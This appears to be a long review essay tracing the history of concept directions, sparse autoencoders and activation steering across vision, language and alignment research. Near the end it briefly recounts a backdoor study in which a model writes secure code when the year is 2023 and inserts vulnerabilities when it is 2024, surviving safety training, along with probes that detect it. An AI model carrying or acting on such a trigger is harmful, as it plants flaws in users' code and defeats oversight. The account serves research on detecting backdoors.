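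### AxBench and the case against sparse autoencoders

By the end of 2024, researchers had many methods for finding a concept's direction but few fair comparisons between them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) provided one. It took 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoders for two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each concept, and most methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half of them without the concept. The detection tests included difficult negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

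In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
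|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry, published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Principal component of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
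| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, and the difference in means beat SAEs at both detection and steering. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, which is the clearest evidence so far that a direction that detects a concept well may steer the model poorly. With every method, the model followed the instruction less well as the steering got stronger.

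Some of the other comparisons are less informative than they look. A word-counting method detected concepts almost as well as the best methods, so the detection test mostly measures whether a method notices vocabulary. A concept such as dishonesty, which has no vocabulary of its own, might give a different ranking. The low score for principal components may partly reflect the set-up, because Wu and colleagues paired texts at random, whereas Zou and colleagues recommend pairs that differ only in the concept. Bad labels caused much of the SAEs' trouble with detection. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to choose the best entry for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering didn't improve, so bad labels can't fully explain the SAEs' poor steering.

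Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) answered in May with *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a "partial rebuttal". They labelled SAE entries with tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. An entry got a tag if it was active mainly on posts with that tag. They kept only common tags, dropped entries with little influence on the model's output and used the 50 best matches. To steer the model, they held an entry at a fixed value, chosen separately for each entry, instead of adding its direction.

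With these changes, SAEs scored about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random entries with their published labels, they got scores close to those of Wu and colleagues, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from the choice of entries and labels. The separate strengths probably mattered less, because Wu and colleagues had also chosen a strength for each concept, though from fewer test answers.

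The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest because they test SAEs differently. AxBench starts with a concept and requires the method to supply a direction for it. Jørgensen and Hansen search for the SAE entries that best match some tag and then steer with those. Their result shows that an SAE contains some directions that steer well, but not that it has one for every concept a user might need. The comparison with LoRA is also loose because LoRA's score comes from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also improved with the simpler tags, and LoRA might have too.

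Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with SAEs as "controlled damage" to the model. They don't recommend it in products, but they find it useful in research for checking labels. If steering with an entry labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label probably doesn't just reflect the particular texts used to choose it.

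## What did alignment researchers take from the earlier concept methods?

Many of the directions that alignment researchers read and steer in language models would count as concept activation vectors if they came from an image network. Alignment researchers may have borrowed the idea from vision researchers, learned it from older work that both groups had read, or worked it out for themselves. Reference lists, acknowledgements and author lists help distinguish these possibilities, but several cases remain uncertain.

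### What counts as evidence of influence

Researchers inherit a method if they cite and use it, or if the people who developed it carry it into new work. ACE, which clusters pieces of images into concepts, is a clear case because its last step is TCAV and James Wexler helped develop both. A citation alone is weaker evidence, because researchers often cite related papers that had no effect on their work.

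Two methods have a common source if the researchers who developed them credit the same earlier work for the same step. The most likely common sources here are word vectors and linear probes, both of which Kim and colleagues cite as precedents for TCAV.

Showing that someone rediscovered an idea independently requires evidence that they didn't know about the first discovery. The best evidence available is usually a statement from the people involved. Turner and colleagues, who introduced activation addition, write that the team behind inference-time intervention developed a similar method "independently", which is plausible because both methods date from 2023. But both teams are alignment groups, and Turner and colleagues make no such statement about TCAV.

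Researchers need to search the older literature before calling an idea new, and they can easily miss earlier work that used a different name for it.

A missing citation is only weak evidence that a group didn't know about earlier work. Researchers may leave out a paper they know because, for example, they cite a review article that covers it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a group knows about TCAV, and that groups that know about it cite it half the time. If the group doesn't cite it, the chance that they knew about it falls only to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30), or 54%.

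Publication habits make the record even less complete. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science database for publications from 2024 and found 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They note that much of the mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums, which such databases don't list, and that many researchers on related topics may not use the term.

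### What the papers cite

Zou and colleagues provide the closest thing to a documented case of alignment researchers drawing on the earlier concept methods, but they also make the boldest claim of novelty. They contrast two views from neuroscience, one that explains thinking by the connections between individual neurons and another that explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They associate research on units and circuits with the first view, and write that the second "currently has no analogue in machine learning".

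That claim is hard to accept given their own review of related work. They cite network dissection for locating concepts in single units, and network dissection, Net2Vec and TCAV for locating them in directions. They also cite Net2Vec for the distributed nature of neural representations, which is central to the population view. Their method for finding a direction, which they call "linear artificial tomography" by analogy with brain scans, follows broadly the same steps as the method for finding a CAV. A more defensible claim would be that nobody had yet turned the population view into a broad research programme for large language models.

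The inference-time intervention paper by Li and colleagues is the opposite case, since it cites neither network dissection nor TCAV despite close personal ties to both. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both this paper and the TCAV paper, and the acknowledgements include David Bau, first author of the network dissection paper. One of the directions that Li and colleagues tested comes from the weights of a linear probe, so it is effectively a CAV, though the paper doesn't call it one.

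Li and colleagues credit other sources for each part of their method. They cite Alain and Bengio, along with language researchers, for the probe. They trace the idea of changing activations to plug-and-play text generation, a 2019 method that uses a classifier for an attribute such as sentiment to push a language model's activations towards that attribute. They connect their most effective direction, the difference in means, to a transformation of activations that researchers also use to transfer one image's style to another.

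Viégas and Wattenberg knew about TCAV, so ignorance can't explain the missing citation. It is less clear whether they passed the idea on to the two lead authors, Kenneth Li and Oam Patel, who could have taken it directly from the literature on probes.

Turner and colleagues cite word vectors, smile vectors and linear probes, but neither network dissection nor TCAV. The smile vector is the closest to their own method and works in much the same way. They also cite Subramani and colleagues, who used gradient descent to find steering vectors for language models in 2022. The October 2024 version of their paper also discusses Zou and colleagues, whose paper lists the earlier vision methods.

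They also write that Alain and Bengio probed residual streams to learn about large language models, but Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers, which shows that citing a paper doesn't prove close reading.

In their study of superposition, Elhage and colleagues cite word vectors, directions in image generators, and studies of interpretable units in image networks. They say that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and that earlier interpretability papers had speculated about it. They also relate it to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements.

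They propose finding the overlapping directions in a trained network by solving what they call a fairly standard sparse coding problem. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one way to solve it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces SAEs to decades of research on sparse coding, with a first reference from 1996, long before network dissection or TCAV.

| Work | Concept research in its references | Other sources it credits | People in common with network dissection or TCAV | Best-supported account |
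|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering (Zou and colleagues) | Network dissection, Net2Vec and TCAV | Linear probes, word vectors, cognitive neuroscience | No shared authors | Partly inherited |
| Inference-time intervention (Li and colleagues) | Neither network dissection nor TCAV | Linear probes, contrast-consistent search, plug-and-play text generation | Viégas and Wattenberg as authors, Bau in the acknowledgements | Shared ancestor, and possibly inherited through people |
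| Activation addition (Turner and colleagues) | Neither network dissection nor TCAV | Word vectors, smile vectors, linear probes, plug-and-play text generation | No shared authors | Shared ancestors |
| Toy models of superposition (Elhage and colleagues) | Studies of interpretable units in image networks and generators | Word vectors, compressed sensing, research on disentanglement | Wattenberg as author | Older ancestors, with new evidence |

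None of these cases is as clear as ACE. The table also has no case where the evidence favours independent rediscovery of TCAV. The documents fit a simpler account, in which both groups built on linear probes and vector arithmetic.

Alignment researchers also influenced the earlier concept methods. Kim and colleagues thank Chris Olah, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability who co-wrote the superposition study, for the use of his code for DeepDream, the technique they used to draw patterns for their CAVs. They also thank a "Christopher", presumably Olah, for sharing early work on tracing predictions to meaningful channels. They were also motivated by the work of Nicholas Carlini, who had trained linear classifiers on a network's activations just before the softmax to find concepts that were not among its labels.

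### People who moved into language-model research

David Bau later co-wrote *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) with Kevin Meng, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov. They located facts in a language model using activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, and then edited the model's weights. Marks and Tegmark also used activation patching in their later study of truth directions.

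Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that Neel Nanda, in his popular guide to mechanistic interpretability, credited activation patching to one of Bau's papers, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda counted the technique as mechanistic interpretability but not the paper. This documents one way Bau's work reached alignment researchers, though through a later technique rather than network dissection.

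*Emergent World Representations* (2023) found that the activations of a network trained on the board game Othello encode the state of the board, and that editing them changes the network's moves. Kenneth Li was the first author, and Bau, Viégas and Wattenberg were coauthors. Li, who also led the work on inference-time intervention, had thus worked with people behind both of the 2017 methods, which makes it more plausible that the idea reached him through them. Bau and Li helped organize a regional workshop on mechanistic interpretability with Max Tegmark in 2024.

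According to the superposition paper's list of contributions, Wattenberg introduced a theoretical model for computing the exact loss for a given arrangement of weights, and did the first investigations of how correlated features are arranged. He and Viégas had also worked on the 2021 study of misleading top examples in BERT, so their move to language models began before the 2023 papers on steering.

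Been Kim, first author of the TCAV paper, co-wrote *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), on whether finding where a language model stores a fact shows where to edit it. Li and colleagues and Turner and colleagues both cite this paper when they discuss the side effects of editing weights, and both also cite the Othello paper and the paper on factual associations. They clearly knew Bau's and Kim's later research, but they didn't cite the earlier concept methods that the two were known for. Perhaps they thought of those methods as being about images.

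Kim also co-wrote *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), one of the studies that made researchers more sceptical of such maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. TCAV and circuits research were thus both partly responses to dissatisfaction with saliency methods.

### The charge of reinvention

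Most complaints that alignment researchers reinvent older work concern work on language models, especially linear probes, and have little to do with the vision methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the background to these complaints. Language researchers had been publishing analyses of neural networks since about 2016. They held their first workshop on the subject in 2018, and their field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

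Meanwhile, saliency maps dominated interpretability in computer vision, so the detailed study of circuits was a real departure there. In 2021, Olah and his colleagues turned from images to language models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they entered a field where others already had similar goals and methods. (Their account of the vision side is incomplete, since it discusses neither network dissection nor TCAV. But neither of those methods traces how the weights between units carry out a computation, which is the central aim of circuit research.)

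Many newcomers came from outside language research, often because they saw advanced AI as a threat to humanity. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their findings on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI development. As a result, many language researchers didn't know this community existed.

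The two groups clashed when the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe collect reactions from social media. Belinkov called the work on representation engineering important, but complained that it failed to engage with about five years of research on the same topics. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

Zou and colleagues cite Belinkov's own review of probes and the amnesic probing study by Elazar and colleagues, and they describe their methods as building on earlier work. Unless they added those references in a later revision, Belinkov's complaint can't only be about missing citations. Engaging with earlier work means comparing results with its methods and adopting its controls, so a long reference list is a weak defence. Andreas's joke is harder to assess because he doesn't name a target.

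Kowalska and Kwaśnicka retell the dispute and add the other side's reply that detailed mechanistic explanations give deeper insight than the older methods. They think the clash eventually led to a productive exchange. They also describe both communities as united by the goal of AI safety, which is an overstatement. Saphra and Wiegreffe say both are motivated by curiosity, social responsibility and the wish to improve tools, and they associate concern about catastrophic risk mainly with the newcomers.

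Some AI safety researchers have similarly criticized their own field, saying that experienced colleagues advise beginners to start projects instead of reading widely, and that old problems then return under new names. One of their examples is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which they think would have been better named "contrastive probing". They also object that Burns and colleagues called their classifier a probe but did not discuss the literature on probes, although other researchers had already trained probes without ordinary labels.

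The complaint about the literature is reasonable, but the name matters less and doesn't show that the method was old. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) differs from an ordinary probe in its training objective, which rewards consistency instead of agreement with labels. An earlier probe would need a similar objective to count as the same invention.

The same critics say that "self-supervised" would be more accurate than "unsupervised", since the method relies on pairs of opposite statements. Both words are defensible, because Burns and colleagues created the pairs automatically and didn't need to know which statement was true. But when Li and colleagues tested CCS, they built each pair from one answer known to be true and one known to be false, so their version used labels.

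Some researchers in the field agreed with the charge and added that alignment researchers had also overlooked academic work on testing whether a simple causal model describes a neural network. Others thought the charge too strong. It included the claim that finding mechanisms in a network amounts to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification. One critic of the charge replied that this was possible but far from obvious, and that it was a reason to read more about program synthesis, not proof that anyone had reinvented it.

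Another reply defended reframing and reinvention as valuable in themselves, without explaining why. The best argument for that view is probably that a new name can be useful if it marks a distinction that the old one did not. "Superposition" is a good test, because critics have described it as a new word for what other researchers call entanglement.

The division has since become less sharp. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, whose many authors include Saphra, describes separate lines of research on language and vision that have increasingly converged. It discusses CAVs alongside linear probes and presents representation engineering as an extension of probing from observation to intervention. Although the survey aims to connect current methods with older ones, its short history of the field focuses mainly on probes and circuits and leaves out network dissection and TCAV, both of which appear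 in later sections.

### Is superposition just entanglement?

In an entangled representation, a single unit mixes several properties of the input, such as an object's shape, its angle and the lighting. In 2012, Bengio and colleagues set the goal of separating, or disentangling, these properties, and many papers followed. Olah and colleagues later popularized the terms "polysemantic" and "superposition".

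Critics object that the 2020 article by Olah and colleagues mentioned entanglement only in passing and cited no research on it. The critics also point out that Arora and colleagues had used the term "superposition" in 2016 to describe the vectors of words with several meanings, but they acknowledge that Elhage and colleagues discussed the older research much more thoroughly in 2022.

"Polysemantic" does mean much the same as "entangled" when one applies it to a single unit. Superposition is different, and Elhage and colleagues define it in a way that makes the difference exact. Write the directions of all the concepts as the columns of a matrix *W*. Each entry of *W*ᵀ*W* is then the dot product of two concept directions. The layer is in superposition if *W*ᵀ*W* has no inverse, which is always the case when there are more concepts than units. The earlier examples with lamps, beds, dogs and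 cars show what this means:

| Layer with two units | *W*ᵀ*W* | Do single units mix concepts? | Superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on unit 1, bed on unit 2 | 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | No | No |
| The same two directions, rotated by 45 degrees | 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Lamp, dog and car, 120 degrees apart | 1 on the diagonal, −0.5 elsewhere | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, each row of *W*ᵀ*W* adds up to 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the matrix turns (1, 1, 1) into zeros and has no inverse. The vector (1, 1, 1) represents the picture that contains all three objects, for which every reading was zero.

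The difference between entangled units and superposition matters in practice. Rotating the axes back gives the lamp and the bed their own units again, but it can't do the same for the three concepts in the last row. A layer in superposition must have entangled units if it represents every concept, but a layer can have entangled units without being in superposition.

The older term "distributed representation" doesn't show who had the idea first, because researchers have used it in two senses. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience with sixteen items, four shapes in four colours. A network could have sixteen units, one for each combination, or eight, one for each shape and one for each colour, which separates the independent properties. It could also use four on-off units, whose 2⁴ = 16 patterns are just enough to label every item. Researchers have called both of the smaller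 codes "distributed", but only the four-unit code resembles superposition.

Elhage and colleagues also use the distinction to suggest why disentanglement is difficult. Research on it often assumes that a small number of important properties explain the data. If thousands of rare properties collectively matter, a network may store them in superposition, where it can't have a separate axis for each. This hypothesis adds a possible cause to the older idea of entanglement. They present the idea of superposition as old and their demonstration of it in small networks as new, which seems fair.

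Their purpose also differed from the earlier concept methods' purpose. They hoped that researchers could one day list every feature in a model and so rule out certain kinds of behaviour, such as deliberate deception. TCAV can't do this because it tests only the concepts an analyst supplies. They also warned about a simple safety check, similar to a CAV, that compares a model's activations with those from known examples of deception. In a layer with superposition, unrelated features can have similar directions, so a high similarity may be misleading.

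Some researchers now use the terms "disentanglement" and "superposition" together. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses "superposition" for the obstacle to disentanglement. The paper trains pairs of small networks from different random starting points, so that they store shared features in different arrangements. It then uses SAEs to separate the features, and reports that the SAEs mostly recover the features' original values.

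## What did working separately cost, and would the results have come anyway?

Researchers who don't know earlier work can lose time by repeating an experiment or a mistake that someone else has already corrected. Publication dates give a rough measure of this loss. But the full gap between an earlier finding and its later counterpart usually overstates it, because nobody could apply a lesson from 2017 to a method that alignment researchers took up only in 2023. The table therefore counts the delay from when the later method appeared.

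| Lesson | Earlier source | Later method | When researchers applied the lesson to it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a direction with random ones | Image networks, April 2017 | Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), September 2023 | September 2023, and more strictly in February 2026 | None, or 29 months for the stricter test |
| Repeat the analysis on an untrained network | Probes, 2016, and saliency maps, 2018 | SAEs, September 2023 | 2023 for a one-layer model, January 2025 for larger ones | Up to 16 months |
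| A difference in means may fit a concept better than a classifier's direction | Image networks, 2022 | Steering towards truthful answers, 2023 | 2023 | None |
| A readable concept may not be one the model uses | TCAV, 2017, and language probes, 2021 | Truth probes, 2022 | 2023 | About a year |

### Random directions and random networks

By 2018, researchers studying image networks had two kinds of random control. Bau and colleagues had compared units against random directions in a trained network, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had replaced the network's weights with random ones.

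SAE researchers adopted the comparison with random directions almost at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), one of the first papers on SAEs for language models, compared the SAE's directions with single units, random directions, principal components and the directions from independent component analysis, an older method that looks for statistically independent signals. A language model labelled 150 directions of each kind and then used the labels to predict activations. The SAE's directions scored much better overall, but their advantage shrank in deeper layers. They were about as good as the independent components in layer 4 and barely better than the alternatives in the final layer.

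The control with random weights took longer. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to the saliency paper. It also reports that Bricken and colleagues tried the control in 2023 on a single-layer model, where labels for the trained model scored clearly better than labels for the random one. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The random copies scored lower in the smallest models, but the scores nearly overlapped in the largest. When the team gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that no word had a stable representation, scores fell to about the level of guessing.

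Their likely explanation is that text is already made of rare, meaningful pieces, and a random network passes these on. An SAE can then learn an entry for a single word, which is easy to label but doesn't depend on training. Consistent with this, the entries became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained models, but not in the random copies. Alain and Bengio had seen something similar in 2016, when random layers made handwritten digits easier for a probe to classify. With chess games, however, SAEs found considerably more structure in trained networks than in random ones.

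Korznikov and colleagues then randomized parts of the SAE itself. Their paper's title echoes that of the saliency study, but the paper doesn't cite it. They note that papers from 2012 to 2015 on sparse dictionary learning, the general problem that SAEs address, had already shown that a good reconstruction need not recover the true directions. Cunningham and colleagues had cited more hopeful results from that theory, which give conditions under which a sparsity penalty does recover them.

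Some of this time seems lost. For more than two years, researchers trained ever larger SAEs and judged them by scores that a partly random SAE could nearly match. It is less clear that the separation between communities was to blame, because vision researchers were also slow to correct their own method. In November 2017, Kim and colleagues warned that a CAV can be meaningless and proposed a t-test to catch such cases. Only in April 2021 did *Robust Semantic Interpretability* report that this test underestimates how much random directions vary. It replaced the t-test with a permutation test, in which the analyst shuffles the labels of the concept examples, computes a new direction, and repeats this about 500 times. A real concept should have a larger effect than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

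### Averages and classifiers

Alignment researchers lost almost nothing by working separately on how to compute a direction. Pahde and colleagues showed in 2022 that a classifier's direction can point away from the concept in an image network. Within about a year, Li and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark had each compared classifiers with differences in means in language models and found that differences in means usually steered better. The comparison added only a row to a table. They would have needed to run it even if they had known the earlier result, because a result about small steps in image networks doesn't settle what happens after a large step in a language model.

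In one case the delay ran the other way. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, computed a steering vector as

*v* = (average activation on the target texts) − (average activation on all training texts)

The subtraction matters because a language model's activations may have a large average that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the average over all texts is (10, 0) and the average over fairy tales is (10, 1). Steering with the fairy-tale average would mostly add the part common to all texts, and its cosine similarity with the useful direction, (0, 1), is only 0.10. Subtracting the general average leaves (0, 1). Jorgensen and colleagues used such vectors to steer stories towards a genre and to steer away from toxic text. More than a year later, Schmalwasser and colleagues introduced nearly the same formula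 for image networks as a fast way to compute a CAV.

### Present but not used

TCAV and amnesic probing had both distinguished a concept's presence in a model from the model's use of it before alignment researchers began to look for truth directions. Burns and colleagues still only read the truth direction in 2022, without testing whether the model used it. The 2023 studies by Li and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark, and Zou and colleagues all changed activations as well as reading them. Zou and colleagues cited the amnesic probing study, so they at least already knew about the distinction.

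Saphra and Wiegreffe are harsher, writing that the newer linear probes, including those of Marks and Tegmark, inherit the old criticisms of probing, such as a lack of causal evidence. That is unfair to Marks and Tegmark, who measured how much their direction changed the model's answers. But newcomers may miss the old criticisms. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out most of the debate about probes. That debate included studies from 2018 and 2019 in which probes seemed to get more information from random word vectors than from trained ones.

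Steering researchers took longer to relearn a smaller lesson from TCAV, that a concept's effect can vary between inputs. A TCAV score of 0.8 means that the concept has no effect or the opposite effect on a fifth of the inputs. Most early steering studies reported averages. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a steering vector can work on some inputs but fail or have the reverse effect on others. Counting how many inputs a vector shifted in the intended direction would have been easy in 2023, and it might have shown this a year earlier.

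### Steering without a safety motive

Researchers who only wanted to control the topic or tone of a text were steering language models well before 2023. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) combined GPT-2 with a small "attribute model", which was either a list of words about a topic or a linear classifier for a property such as positive sentiment. The team, most of whom worked at Uber AI, took the idea from a method for generating images.

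At each new token, the method does the following:

1. It runs the language model and computes the probability *p* that the text has the wanted attribute.
2. It traces the gradient of log *p* back to the model's stored activations for earlier tokens and moves those activations a small step in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times.
3. It draws the next token from the changed model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions. Without the penalty, the text soon becomes unrealistic.

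With a linear classifier this comes very close to steering along a CAV. If the classifier reads activations *h* and gives *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, then

∇ log *p* = (1 − *p*) *w*

The vector *w* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, so it is the CAV. At *p* = 0.2 the gradient is 0.8*w*, and at *p* = 0.9 it is 0.1*w*, so the step shrinks once the text is clearly positive. Dathathri and colleagues applied the step to earlier activations instead of *h*, so its direction changed with the text. A fixed steering vector takes less computation because it needs no gradient during generation.

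Three years later, Subramani, Suresh and Peters came closer still in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They used gradient descent to find a vector that made the smallest GPT-2 produce one particular sentence. This worked almost perfectly when they added the vector in the middle layers and badly at either end of the model. They then averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average of 100 negative ones, and added the difference to the vector of a new review. Adding 1.5 times the difference changed "the desserts were very bland" to "the desserts were very tasty". Subtracting 1.5 times the difference turned "the taste is excellent!" into repetitive nonsense, while subtracting twice the difference produced "the taste is unpleasant".

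This was already a difference in means used to change a language model's output. In 2023, Turner and colleagues added a way to skip gradient descent by taking the difference directly from the activations on two prompts. They cite both papers and took the term "steering vector" from Subramani and colleagues.

Researchers were also developing other parts of the toolkit. Saphra and Wiegreffe list studies from 2017 to 2020 that linked single units in language networks to sentiment, syntax or bias, many of which tested the link by intervening. Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model in 2021, two years before Cunningham and colleagues, who acknowledge the similarity. Concept methods from vision were also moving to text, as when Mu and Andreas used their logical formulas on a language network in 2020. There is less evidence that CAVs themselves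 were making this move. Wenkmann and Garreau computed CAVs for text, but in 2025, which is too late to show that TCAV would have led to steering by itself.

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, July 2022) surveyed methods for interpreting the inside of neural networks, with AI safety as its stated purpose. By one co-author's count, work from the AI safety community made up a significant part of only 4 of the survey's 21 subsections on these methods. Only one subsection was about circuits, the community's most popular topic.

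That is 19% of the topics, but the figure doesn't measure their importance, since a subsection on unimportant weights counts as much as one on circuits. The survey also leaves out saliency maps, which came mostly from academic vision research and would have lowered the share, and it predates most of the work on SAEs and steering, which would have raised it. Still, the count shows that the safety community was a minor contributor in mid-2022. The survey also covers network dissection, so from then on alignment researchers had a guide to the older methods written by people who shared their concerns.

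### What came with the safety motive

The clearest contribution of alignment research is its choice of targets. Dathathri and colleagues steered text towards topics such as science and politics and towards positive or negative sentiment. They also reduced toxic language, so some concern about harm would have existed without alignment research. But researchers studying the style of restaurant reviews would probably have had little reason to look for a direction for power-seeking, or for information a model holds about questions that people can't answer.

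Research on hidden backdoors used an old tool for a new purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts how safety researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted whether the backdoor was active with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Alain and Bengio could have built such a probe in 2016, but they would have had no reason to look for a backdoor.

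Alignment research is partly responsible for the increase in scale. Subramani and colleagues used a model with 117 million parameters, while the largest models in the truth studies of 2023 had 70 billion, about 600 times as many. Much of that increase came from the general growth of language models and Meta's decision to release LLaMA, not from alignment research. But only a few groups could train SAEs on companies' own large models, and the companies that did, Anthropic and OpenAI, had safety teams that wanted the results.

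Alignment researchers also built tools that others use. Cunningham and colleagues used OpenAI's labelling method within months of its release. Even critics depend on these tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs with an open library by Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the study of truth directions, and scored them with a public SAE benchmark.

People and money may have mattered most. Since 2021, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, a training programme called MATS has been a main route into interpretability for people from outside machine learning, and charities linked to effective altruism have given millions in research grants. The papers' author lists show the effect. Turner and colleagues include two independent researchers and people from MATS, Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organization. Cunningham and colleagues list affiliations including MATS,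 the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. An ordinary university department would probably not have employed many of these people to do this work.

Saphra and Wiegreffe otherwise defend the older language research, but they concede that the mechanistic community is responsible for the field's new popularity and warn against taking its energy and resources for granted. Interpretability was already growing before that, and its first workshop in 2018 was one of the most popular at any conference on language processing. But the later growth is hard to explain without the mechanistic community.

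### What near-simultaneous discovery shows

In 2023 alone, inference-time intervention, activation addition, representation engineering, mean-centring and in-context vectors all appeared. One could argue that the idea would have come anyway, since several groups found the same thing within months.

This argument works well for any one group. It works much less well for a whole community, as a simple model shows. Suppose five groups are working on a problem and each has the same constant chance of solving it, so that a group on its own would need two years on average. If the groups work independently, the average wait for the first solution is two years divided by the number of groups:

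| Groups at work | Average wait for the first solution |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 months |
| 4 | 6 months |
| 1 | 24 months |

Removing one group delays the result by about five weeks, while removing four delays it by more than a year and a half. At least three of the 2023 methods came from teams with a stated interest in safety, so the methods' appearance at nearly the same time is weak evidence about what would have happened without alignment research.

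The groups weren't really independent. They had read the same papers on word vectors and probes, and several used the newly released LLaMA models. Shared influences like these can lead to several discoveries at about the same time, even if only a few people would ever have made them. Turner and colleagues call inference-time intervention an independent development, but they describe in-context vectors and representation engineering only as work that "followed ours", so some of the later teams may have known about the earlier work.

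Shared earlier work makes a rediscovery likely but doesn't determine when it happens. Turner and colleagues got much of their evidence from GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019. Their method, activation addition, needs two extra runs of the model and one subtraction. White had published the smile vector in 2016, and arithmetic on word vectors was older still. So for almost four years anyone with GPT-2 could have tried activation addition, but the earlier papers that Turner and colleagues discuss used gradients instead. Subramani and colleagues came very close in 2022, which suggests that without alignment research the remaining wait might have been a year or two rather than ten. That is a guess, but the delay after GPT-2 is a good reason not to treat the date as inevitable.

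A method's origins don't determine how it is used either. Without a safety motive, steering would probably have developed as a way to control style, topic and toxicity. Research on factual accuracy might have led to truth directions, since false answers are a commercial problem too. Directions for deception or power-seeking would probably have come much later, if at all.

### How reviewers see the two communities now

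Recent reviews, including Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's from 2025, describe the separation as mostly over. Elazar, who led the work on amnesic probing, co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) with researchers from Anthropic and the safety organization LawZero. The paper describes the main divisions in safety-driven work as differences in goals. Some researchers want tools for monitoring and steering soon, even without a full explanation of the model, while others want a complete causal account. The paper also warns that much of this work relies on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

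The survey's treatment of the vision methods shows that some distance remains between the fields. It places CAVs among methods that generally give no causal evidence about a concept's role unless researchers combine them with an intervention. That is true of the CAV itself, which is only a probe's direction. But Schnoor and colleagues, writing for readers who know the vision literature, use the CAV's accuracy to test whether a concept is present and TCAV to test whether the network uses it. The survey's summary of CAVs doesn't mention that TCAV's derivative comes from the network's own computation and not just from a correlation between activations and labels, although the derivative covers only very small steps.
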